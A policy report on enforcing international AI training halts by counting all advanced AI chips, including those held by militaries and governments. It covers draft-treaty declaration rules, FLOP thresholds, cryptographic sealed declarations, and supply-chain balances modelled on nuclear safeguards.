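# Counting all advanced AI chips, whoever owns them, to bring state AI programs under training halts

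## Training halts, AI chips and the gap left by state programs

A training halt is an agreement that forbids AI training above a set scale, either immediately or once a stated condition is met. During training, computers process huge amounts of data and adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Most proposed halts would allow small training runs and leave inference largely unrestricted, so companies could keep serving the models they already have.

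No agreement between states to halt AI training is in force. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when Miotti, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide limit on the computation that goes into advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, later published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit large training runs until researchers know how to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people are safe. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

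### Why the proposals control chips

Developers need data, algorithms and computing hardware to train a model. Data and algorithms can be copied almost for free and moved across borders undetected, so hardware is by far the easiest of the three to control. The most important hardware is the AI chip, a processor specialised for training and running large AI models and usually housed in a data center. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of this computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Few firms can make these chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

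Price and quantity also help distinguish frontier developers from private individuals. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type, cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Frontier developers need far more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI work as using thousands of high-end chips over several months, and notes that the leading projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

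AI chips are not clearly distinct from other advanced processors. Today's AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and circuits built for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks, but designs change. Scher and colleagues therefore count computing capacity and rely less on a chip's label. Their unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100 chip, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two, so a state can add up chips of different makes and generations.

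### How much training, and how fast

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOP per second, which measures speed. A FLOP threshold limits the total as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what people actually worry about. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can estimate the number of operations in advance, and an inspector can check it.

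Four proposals from 2025 set very different ceilings on training runs. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling above which closer scrutiny begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the proposals and lists that figure as a strict limit. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, which makes this reading somewhat more credible. The same comparison gives 10^27 for *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Aguirre also proposes 10^27, as a starting value that governments could adjust.

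The lowest of these limits would have restricted training immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice partly by the strength of current models and partly by the algorithmic progress expected before any agreement takes effect. A limit of 10^27 FLOP, by contrast, was higher than any training run Aguirre knew of at the time of writing.

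The time a group of chips needs to reach a training threshold is the threshold divided by the number of useful operations the chips perform per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, which developers can also use for training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and chips working at half their rated speed, which they regard as realistic if optimistic. That gives about 10^15 useful operations per second per chip. Sixteen chips perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second and reach 10^24 operations in 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years. Ten thousand chips perform 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^24 in 10^5 seconds, about 28 hours, and 10^27 in 10^8 seconds, a little over three years.

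| Limit on one training run | Proposal | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 2 years | 12 days | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 20 years | 4 months | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 2,000 years | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

These times assume that big clusters work as efficiently as small ones, which makes the big ones look somewhat faster than they are. The chips do not all have to be in one building. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers could spread out large-scale training using about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required between chips, and still get comparable models. A state's total number of chips across its sites therefore matters, as well as the size of its largest data center.

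How complete a count of chips has to be depends largely on the training limit. A state that hid 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to train a model that reached a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but only 12 days if the limit were 10^24. There is pressure to lower the limit over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues put the historical trend at a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about a ninth of that in two years. A fixed limit therefore protects against less and less unless the agreement also slows research on algorithms, which their draft would restrict for this reason.

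### What an exemption for state owners would do

Rules on AI often exempt the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act, which already uses FLOP thresholds, exempts military AI, as Aguirre points out. A law on products for sale can still work with that exemption, but a training halt probably can't, because armies and companies can use the same AI chips and ownership can be transferred by signing a document.

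Suppose a halt binds companies only, and a firm with 100,000 H100s sells 10,000 of them to its country's defence ministry. The ministry could pass 10^24 FLOP a little over a day after switching them on. The firm could also keep the chips where they are and rent them to the ministry by remote access, as cloud providers routinely do. That run would be legal if the exemption depends on who uses the chips. If it depends on who owns them, the ministry can still buy the chips and hire the firm's engineers to operate them.

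An exemption for state owners would do damage even if no government abused it. Scher and colleagues doubt that a scheme in which owners voluntarily submit their chips for monitoring would give enough assurance, partly because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. An exemption would leave declaration voluntary for state owners, so holding uncounted chips would be lawful and neither side could dispel the suspicion. According to Aguirre, this kind of distrust leads people to answer any proposal to stop by saying that the rival will rush ahead, so no participant can stop alone. Baker and colleagues likewise think that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

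Baker and colleagues also observe that a cheater who wants to avoid detection will choose the route where detection is least likely, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Exempting military sites would leave an unchecked route open to the owners with the most money and the strongest motive to cheat.

Governments do have reasons to want the exemption. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of a tradeoff between transparency and security, which is sharpest where basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Arms control also has precedents for leaving out what states cannot verify. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The treaty had value because it ended tests in the air and the sea, but testing continued underground,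 and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed a second treaty to cap those explosions at 150 kilotons. The equivalent outcome for a training halt would be large training runs continuing at defence sites, where they could produce models as dangerous as those trained anywhere else.

Including state owners also restricts the armed forces less than it might seem. Under a halt on large training runs, a military could still run existing models and train small ones, and Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. The armed forces would give up the option of secretly training their own frontier model. The draft by Scher and colleagues applies its ban on large training runs to each state as well as every entity within its jurisdiction, and leaves room for less intrusive inspection at sensitive facilities.

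### One count for every owner

In this report, owner-neutral accounting means declaring and tracking all AI chips in a country under one rule, whether a company, ministry, army or intelligence service holds them. Each state would keep an up-to-date register of the quantity and location of its chips. Whether a group of chips goes on the register would depend only on its computing capacity. If a company sold 10,000 chips to the army, the entry would change but the national total would stay the same. This approach appeals to governments largely because inspectors could in principle confirm the total without learning what a defence site uses its chips for.

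That appeal depends on treating how many chips exist, where they are, and what they are used for as separate questions. Factory and sales records might establish that 50,000 chips entered a country without showing which buildings hold them. An inspector may confirm that one of those buildings holds 10,000 chips without learning whether they are serving users or are halfway through a prohibited training run. Baker and colleagues describe going from locating a data center to determining its use as a large step. It requires chip-use verification, meaning checks on the activity of declared chips, which generally intrudes further on a secret site than counting does.

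Public figures do not show how many frontier AI chips the US or Chinese government holds. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. None of these categories separates out government-held chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

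An unknown owner is not necessarily a secret state program. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, though they warned that this could change as governments recognised what was at stake. A secret program would not have to be large by industry standards to exceed the strictest of the four limits. Ten thousand H100s could do so in little more than a day, and they would be about one in every 2,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's total.

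## What states would declare about their chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include a register of chip locations. They expect most existing chips to enter the register when states declare them on joining. Much of what inspectors can later count therefore depends on the declaration rules. Scher and colleagues set out such rules in Articles II and V of their draft treaty.

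### Which chips count

Article II defines AI chips broadly. The definition covers graphics processors, Google's TPUs and other accelerators, and may extend to hardware designed for another purpose if someone can effectively repurpose it. A state must declare any covered cluster, meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. A state would not have to declare two servers with eight H100s each, but if a third were added in the same building, it would have to declare all 24 chips.

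The draft measures capacity by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers scores 15,824, and 16 of them score 253,184. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers gets the same score in either format, so its owner cannot change the score by switching formats. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes matters for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Ten H200s would be a covered cluster on memory alone. Scher and colleagues included this limit to prevent developers from spreading a prohibited training run over many small groups of chips.

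Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or they work together over a network. Few internet connections outside data centers are that fast, so the rule should rarely apply to private individuals.

The threshold of 16 is a compromise between safety and what states can find. A training run on sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the draft's training limit, but only about a week to reach the level where monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would still consider lowering the threshold to eight.

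Smaller groups of chips can lawfully stay off the register, and they could add up. A ministry with 16 H100s in each of 1,000 offices would hold 16,000, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft forbids states from splitting up or rotating chips to avoid declaration. Connecting the offices for one job would create a covered cluster, but until then the chips would not appear on the register. Scher and colleagues require only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of these loose chips because they expect few of them. That seems fair for private buyers, but a government that knows the threshold can keep each group of chips below it. Negotiators could close much of this gap by making each ministry declare the sum of its smaller holdings.

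### Entries, deadlines and removals

Under Article V, the register records the location, type and quantity of the chips in each covered cluster, the links between the chips, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where available. The links are useful to inspectors because training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. The register is not required to include the chips' owner, operator or user.

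Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its covered clusters and submit the register to the Coalition Technical Body, the international inspectorate that the draft would create. By the same deadline, it would have to bring all of these clusters into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, but some smaller clusters would have to move. Private owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

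The 120-day deadline is long for the largest data centers, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 10^27 operations in that time, a thousand times the draft's limit. The training ban would already apply, but inspectors might not yet have a complete list of sites to check. Scher and colleagues discuss a staged alternative in which states declare data centers with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. They worry that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips. But if the last stage still ended on day 120, owners of small clusters would have no more time than under a single deadline, and inspectors could start on the largest sites months earlier.

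States then update the register at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and report it as soon as practicable. If states follow these rules, recorded locations should rarely be far out of date, even between updates.

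Broken and surplus chips stay on the register, counted as working, until the technical body has overseen their destruction and received a certificate. Without this rule, a state could easily hide chips by falsely reporting them as scrapped. A state with 500,000 chips could hide 10,000 in a year by writing off 2 percent of them this way.

### Two earlier designs

Two papers describe somewhat different records. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a directory that links every data-center AI chip to its owner. Inspectors would use it to draw a random sample of an owner's chips and check their activity logs. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adapts the accounts that states keep of their nuclear material. Baker offers his design as evidence that reliable chip accounts are possible and says it is not a policy recommendation.

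| | Shavit | Baker | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Data-center AI chips, with a possible exemption for individuals | Cutting-edge AI chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Main contents | Chip identifier and owner | Chip identifier, location and specifications | Location, type, quantity, links, and identifiers where available |
| Changes | Update after resale or damage | Regular updates | Update every 90 days, with 14 days' notice of transfers |
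| Removal | Investigation if many chips disappear | Supervised destruction, or storage until obsolete | Supervised destruction with a certificate |

Shavit's directory starts at the factory. Each holder is responsible for the silicon wafers, and later the chips cut from them, until the next holder takes over. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, the directory records the chip and its owner. This works well for new chips but leaves out older ones. Shavit noted that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023 and that governments might not be able to locate many of them. To cover these older chips, Article V requires states to declare what they already have.

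Baker's accounts also cover the machines that make chips, and an accompanying rule allows data-center-quality chips only in production facilities, data centers, storage, elimination facilities or time-limited transit between them. If an inspector found a rack of such chips in an office basement, its presence there would break the rule, so the inspector would not need to show what anyone was doing with it.

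For state clusters, location is a better basis for the register than ownership. A sale to an intelligence service changes the owner, and the service may refuse to be named, but the chips still have to be in some building. Shavit's identifier for every chip is also worth keeping, because it lets inspectors check whether the chips in that building are the ones that left the factory.

### When owner, operator and user differ

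Article V makes each state responsible for all covered clusters within its jurisdiction. If a defence ministry rents 10,000 chips from a cloud company, the chips appear once, at the company's data center, and the rental does not change the entry. A register organised by user would work less well because the company and the ministry might both list the chips, or each might expect the other to list them, and because cloud customers can change from hour to hour.

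If a contractor runs a cluster that a ministry owns, the state is still responsible for declaring it. But the contractor probably has the better inventory, because its staff install and replace the chips. National law could therefore require whoever has physical custody of the chips to report them.

Clusters on military bases abroad are harder to assign, because the host country and the visiting force could each say that the other has jurisdiction. Counting by territory would settle this by having the host declare the cluster, using figures supplied by the visiting force. But a territorial count does not measure all the computing power a government can use. If a ministry rents 10,000 chips in another country, for example, they are not included in its own country's total.

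In the United States, classified computing is mostly separate from the commercial cloud. In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan*, Carroll (2026), a Space Force major, describes dedicated data centers, typically on military bases and staffed only by US citizens. Carroll proposes letting the military also run classified work on commercial chips in an emergency, much as it can already call on civilian aircraft. This would leave the count unchanged but could disrupt inspections, since a data center that inspectors had visited for years might suddenly become a defence site. The agreement would have to state that inspection rights continue when the user changes, because otherwise a ministry could close a data center to inspectors by renting it.

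### Chips in weapons and vehicles

None of the three designs has a separate rule for chips built into weapons, vehicles or ships. Under Article II, a drone with one or two small processors would fall far below the threshold, but a depot full of vehicles might exceed it. If 200 vehicles each carried a tenth of an H100-equivalent, parking them together would create a covered cluster of 20 H100-equivalents on a literal reading of the text.

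A warship with 24 H100s in its server room carries a covered cluster, which Article V requires to be in a declared facility open to physical inspection. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach such facilities from an international airport within 12 hours, which is hardly possible when the ship is at sea. Baker's rule would keep data-center-quality chips off ships.

Negotiators could exempt processors permanently installed in a vehicle, up to a fixed capacity, and count spares and loose modules as ordinary stock. Alternatively, they could assign a standard number of H100-equivalents to each type of vehicle. The US-Russian New START treaty used a similar shortcut for nuclear weapons, attributing a set number of warheads to a delivery system instead of monitoring the warheads directly (Perry and Zhukov, 2025, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*).

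Either approach would probably lose little. Ten thousand vehicles with a tenth of an H100-equivalent each would hold 1,000 H100-equivalents in total, spread over processors that lack fast links between them and so are poorly suited to training a large model. Ships' server rooms deserve more attention, because their chips could be the same as those in a data center.

### How much detail to require from defence sites

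Article V has no exemption for defence sites, although Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities. Some governments may still refuse to list every military cluster. Negotiators could then choose between a full list, a single total and a sealed list. For example, a state whose armed forces hold 60,000 H100-equivalents at six sites could list all six, declare only the total, or provide a sealed list.

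With a full list, the state declares all six locations and the chips at each. Inspectors can count the chips at a site or ask to see a random selection of serial numbers, a method Baker takes from Shavit. If a satellite or an informant reveals a seventh covered cluster, the state has broken the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this much openness about nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues point out that their 1991 START I treaty included a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for declared strategic arms.

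With a single total, the state declares only that it has 60,000 chips. Other states can compare this figure with factory and sales records, but finding a secret site proves very little. If a rival discovers a military data center with 20,000 chips, the state can reply that the total already includes them. The rival would have to find more than 60,000 chips to disprove the declaration, and by then it would have located most of the state's military computing without using the register.

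A sealed list keeps the locations secret at first but commits the state to them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work out the message from the string or find a second message that produces the same string. A state can therefore publish the string now and reveal the message later, and anyone can check that the message has not changed. The message must include a random number, because otherwise a rival could hash "10,000 chips", "10,001 chips" and so on until it found a match.

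In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested using cryptography in this way for nuclear declarations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) works out a scheme for North Korea, which had reason to fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would serve as a target list. The scheme divides a map of the country into 151,200 points, about a mile apart, with a sealed entry for every point. Most entries record that nothing is there. A computer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string remains. North Korea would publish only that string.

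North Korea could later open a single entry by revealing its contents and 18 other hashes, one for each level of the tree. Inspectors would recompute the final string from these without learning anything about the other entries. If the United States suspected a particular place, it would send the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether its original declaration included a site there. Inspectors could later visit a declared site to check the details. A special inspection would follow if the place had not been declared.

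Applying this to chips would remove the main weakness of declaring a single total. The state with 60,000 chips could no longer claim that a newly discovered data center had been part of its declaration all along. The scheme would also scale to a large country. The same grid over the contiguous United States would, by a rough calculation, have about five million points and need 23 levels instead of 18. But the agreement would have to limit the number of challenges, or a rival could ask about one point after another until it had the whole map.

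Philippe and colleagues assume that weapons stay where they are, whereas data centers receive and replace chips all the time. Perry and Zhukov designed a system for items that move. Each warhead has a sealed "passport", and every move, repair or dismantlement adds an entry linked to the previous one. With each entry, the state sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the entry follows the treaty's rules without revealing its contents. The other side can later ask the state to open selected fields, such as the location. Until then, the entries do not reveal even the number of warheads. For chips, states would probably need to disclose the total so that others could compare it with production records. A similar proof could in principle show that the sealed entries add up to that total.

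The team behind the warhead system demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The system's main limitation is that cryptography can show that a state has not changed its records, but not that the records were true to begin with. Perry and Zhukov argue that the American and Russian warhead databases are accurate because errors could lead to theft or loss, and because keeping a second, false database would be costly. This argument is weaker for chips because, although AI chips are expensive, no government fears losing one as it would fear losing a warhead. Sealed entries therefore still depend on outside evidence to test the total and to suggest which places to challenge.

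### The precedent of naval reactors

An agreement could instead exempt chips according to their use, as nuclear safeguards do for some nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Paragraph 14 of the agency's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, allows a state to withdraw material from these checks for certain military purposes other than weapons. The clause dates from talks in the early 1970s, and a state has to negotiate with the IAEA before using it. According to InDepthNews, the usual interpretation includes ships, submarines, military space vehicles and reactors for military bases, but nobody has formally defined the permitted activities.

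Decades later, a paper on the IAEA's website still reported no experience of applying it. Australia is the leading test case. Under AUKUS, its security partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States, it plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines fuelled with weapons-grade uranium. The same paper estimates that they will need two tonnes or more. INFCIRC/1213, a critical communication that the IAEA circulated, puts the figure at four tonnes, enough for 160 nuclear explosive devices.

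By 2023 Australia had submitted the required declarations, the IAEA had made a design verification visit and talks on an Article 14 arrangement had begun, according to a statement in Security & Defence PLuS's *AUKUS Briefing Book* (2023). The talks were still continuing in June 2025. The Australian Embassy in Vienna has said that no nuclear material or equipment can be transferred until an arrangement is in place. Australia will receive the fuel in welded power units, and turning the fuel into weapons would require chemical processing plants that Australia does not have and has promised not to seek.

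The dispute is partly about who decides. The critics in INFCIRC/1213 say that AUKUS is not a routine matter between the IAEA and a member state. The UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) answers that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the IAEA may negotiate safeguards with individual states in confidence. The subject was still on the IAEA board's agenda in September 2026. That month South Korea gave formal notice that it wanted to begin Article 14 consultations, The Korea Times reported. Rauf's *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026) counts Australia, Brazil and South Korea as the three states without nuclear weapons that are seeking nuclear-powered submarines, and argues that their programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the safeguards system.

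A similar exemption for chips would be riskier because a ministry could switch chips from logistics to training by loading different software, whereas Australia would need new industrial plants to turn submarine fuel into a bomb. Governments would probably also use the exemption at once, since some armed forces already have AI chips in classified data centers.

Paragraph 14 requires a state that withdraws material from safeguards to keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. This is the one condition in the paragraph worth copying. A chip agreement could relax inspections for some military uses while still counting every chip.

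## Checking declarations against chip production and sales

A government can hide what its army does with AI chips more easily than it can hide the chips' arrival, because each chip was made in a factory and most changed hands at least once on the way. Other states can therefore estimate how many chips a country should hold and compare that figure with its register without entering defence sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret data centers, because few companies supply the chips and the data centers may be hard to find.

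### Where inspectors could count chips

The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the steps that follow. TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the dies. TSMC then joins the dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support.

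Advanced packaging is a much better place to count AI chips than wafer processing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. The other dies went into products such as phones and personal computers. An inspector could therefore learn little about AI chip production from the number of wafers TSMC processed, but almost all the chips on an advanced packaging line would be AI chips. Packaging also takes place about eight weeks before shipment, so inspectors would know the number of new chips well before buyers received them.

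Inspectors can also check the reported number of chips against the amount of memory supplied for them. Each Nvidia B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes, so 28.8 million gigabytes are enough for at most 100,000 B300s. If Nvidia reported making 80,000, it would have to show inspectors the other 5.76 million gigabytes in its warehouses or scrap. Different companies make the memory and package the chips, so at least two of them would have to falsify their records consistently to support a false total.

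A state could stockpile components before joining and assemble them into uncounted chips later, without importing anything that inspectors would notice. The opening inventory should therefore include memory and unpackaged dies as well as finished chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* could not assign about 38 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024 to the four American designers. This is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of US export controls. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers that December. The 38 percent may also include unused capacity and errors in the model, so it does not show how large any stockpile was.

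### What Article VI would add

Companies already keep most of the necessary production and sales records for business reasons. Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the Coalition Technical Body, the proposed inspectorate, monitor AI chips from the making of logic dies and memory through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transport, until they are installed in a declared cluster. The article covers all newly produced AI chips, so it includes those going to an army or intelligence service. Inspectors would track chips ordered by the military to the gate of the receiving site and record the quantity delivered.

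Member states could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking machines would need consensus on the treaty's Executive Council. Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly because a chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. The stricter rule also helps with accounting, since each new factory is another source of chips for inspectors to monitor. Sales of chips or machines to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial.

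The draft's main precedent is the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles and allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors at the exits could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases x-ray it. Exit checks would work poorly for chips, which are small and hard to identify from the outside. Inspectors would need figures from within the plant, like those the IAEA already gets from nuclear facilities. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likewise proposes inspecting chip factories to establish how many chips they make and of what kind, with continuous monitoring as an option.

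Article VI would halt AI chip production where monitoring is not feasible or a state has not put it in place. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a realistic last resort because so few plants exist. They also think nobody can currently build a frontier AI chip factory in secret, because it would have to be so large and complex.

### The balance

With these records, inspectors can calculate the unaccounted difference, the gap between the chips a state should hold and the chips it declares:

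**Unaccounted difference = opening stock + production + imports − exports − certified destruction − declared stock**

Suppose a country starts the year with 500,000 chips. It makes 200,000, imports 400,000, exports 50,000 and destroys 20,000 under supervision. It should then hold 1,030,000. If its register lists only 1,000,000, then 30,000 chips are unaccounted for.

None of the terms depends on who owns the chips. If the state left 60,000 chips at military sites out of its declaration, the difference would grow by 60,000, and inspectors would not need to know whether the army bought them directly, through a contractor or from a cloud company.

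A difference of 30,000 can also have innocent causes. Groups of chips below the 16-H100 threshold may lawfully stay off the register. Other chips may still be with a server maker or in a warehouse. A country that receives a million chips a year and takes eight weeks to install them has about 150,000 uninstalled at any time. Inspectors would have to count this stock separately, or an honest state would seem to be hiding it.

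The first balance is the hardest because there is no verified opening stock. Inspectors would have to go back several years, add up the chips the country made or imported, and subtract those it exported or scrapped. But before the agreement, nobody had to certify that a chip had been destroyed. If owners had scrapped 3 percent of 2 million chips without keeping records, inspectors could not distinguish the resulting gap of 60,000 from a hidden stock of the same size.

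Later balances could start from the previous register and would mostly cover new chips, which inspectors had tracked from the factory. They would be much more precise than the first, but they could not reveal chips that the state had left out at the start. A state planning to cheat would therefore do best to hide chips before it joined. The inspectorate should keep revising the first balance as old invoices and shipping records turn up.

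### How big a gap inspectors would notice

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has produced and imported a total of 2 million H100-equivalents, and that inspectors' estimate of that total has a standard error of 5 percent, or 100,000. If the other terms are exact and errors are normally distributed, an honest state would show an unaccounted difference above 100,000 about one time in six by chance.

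To limit false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors would react only to differences above 1.645 standard errors, or about 165,000 H100-equivalents. But they would catch a state that hid exactly that many only half the time, because chance errors would push the measured difference below the threshold as often as above it. They would catch a state 95 percent of the time only if it hid about 330,000, which is another 1.645 standard errors higher. Their chance of catching a state that hid 100,000 would be about 25 percent. For a state that hid 10,000, it would be about 6 percent, barely above the false alarm rate for an honest state.

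The smallest hidden stock that inspectors would reliably detect is 3.29 standard errors, which is also the width of a 90 percent confidence interval. If experts are 90 percent sure that a country received between 1.8 and 2.2 million chips, a hidden stock has to reach about 400,000 chips before inspectors can reliably detect it from the balance.

Records from more suppliers make the total more accurate only if the mistakes in them are independent. Suppose the 2 million came in equal parts from four suppliers, each with an independent 5 percent error. Some of the errors would cancel out, and the standard error of the total would fall to 50,000. They would not cancel if all four estimates relied on the same wrong assumption, such as the average price of a chip.

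### The nuclear parallel

Nuclear inspectors use almost the same equation. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount physically present. Inspectors take the opening inventory, add increases, subtract decreases and compare the result with the closing inventory.

The glossary distinguishes facilities that handle countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, from plants that process material in bulk. For countable items the difference should be zero, and any other figure is a problem to investigate. A bulk plant will nearly always show some difference because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. The expected standard error is 0.2 percent at uranium enrichment plants, 1 percent at plutonium reprocessing plants and 25 percent for separate waste storage.

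Finished chips can be counted, so in principle the difference should be zero for them as well. In the example, the 5 percent error arises because inspectors estimate chip numbers from sales and prices. If each factory gave them a list of serial numbers, they could treat chips more like fuel assemblies. With better records, inspectors could reliably detect smaller stocks, as the table shows for inflows of 2 million H100-equivalents. The last two columns use the earlier assumption of about 10^15 useful operations per second per chip.

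| Error in the balance | Smallest stock reliably caught | Time for that stock to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 330,000 | 51 minutes | 5 weeks |
| 1%, as in plutonium reprocessing | 66,000 | 4 hours | 6 months |
| 0.2%, as in uranium enrichment | 13,000 | 21 hours | 2.4 years |
| 0.015% | 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |

Chip accounting as accurate as the uranium accounting at an enrichment plant would help to enforce a training limit of 10^27 FLOP. It would do little to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which requires an almost exact count of individual chips or another way to find the missing ones.

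Two further IAEA practices would transfer easily to chips. The agency compares what a shipper says it sent with what the receiver measures. For chips, a seller's record of shipping 10,000 units would have to match the buyer's record of receiving them. The agency also adds up unexplained differences over successive periods. Random errors partly cancel in the running total, but if a state removes a few thousand chips each year, the total keeps growing.

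Accurate accounts at known facilities are not enough. Baker notes that earlier nuclear safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Checking declarations against chip production and sales would similarly miss chips made in a factory that inspectors did not know about, although such a factory is much harder to hide than a data center.

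### What public data can account for

The best public data come from Epoch AI, whose ownership figures Koopmanschap and Barten used in July 2026. They describe its world total as 20.2 million chips, but the figure is in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's capacity at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which fits only if the 20.2 million are also H100-equivalents.

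Counts of physical chips and H100-equivalents differ widely for China, where many chips are relatively slow. Nvidia's H20, for example, was designed to comply with US export rules and has about 15 percent of an H100's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article, lists legal purchases of Nvidia and AMD chips and output of Huawei's Ascend chips. Its figures add up to about 3.2 million physical chips but only 1.16 million H100-equivalents. An inspector who confused the two units would find a false gap of about 2 million. To avoid this, states should balance each chip model separately and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end.

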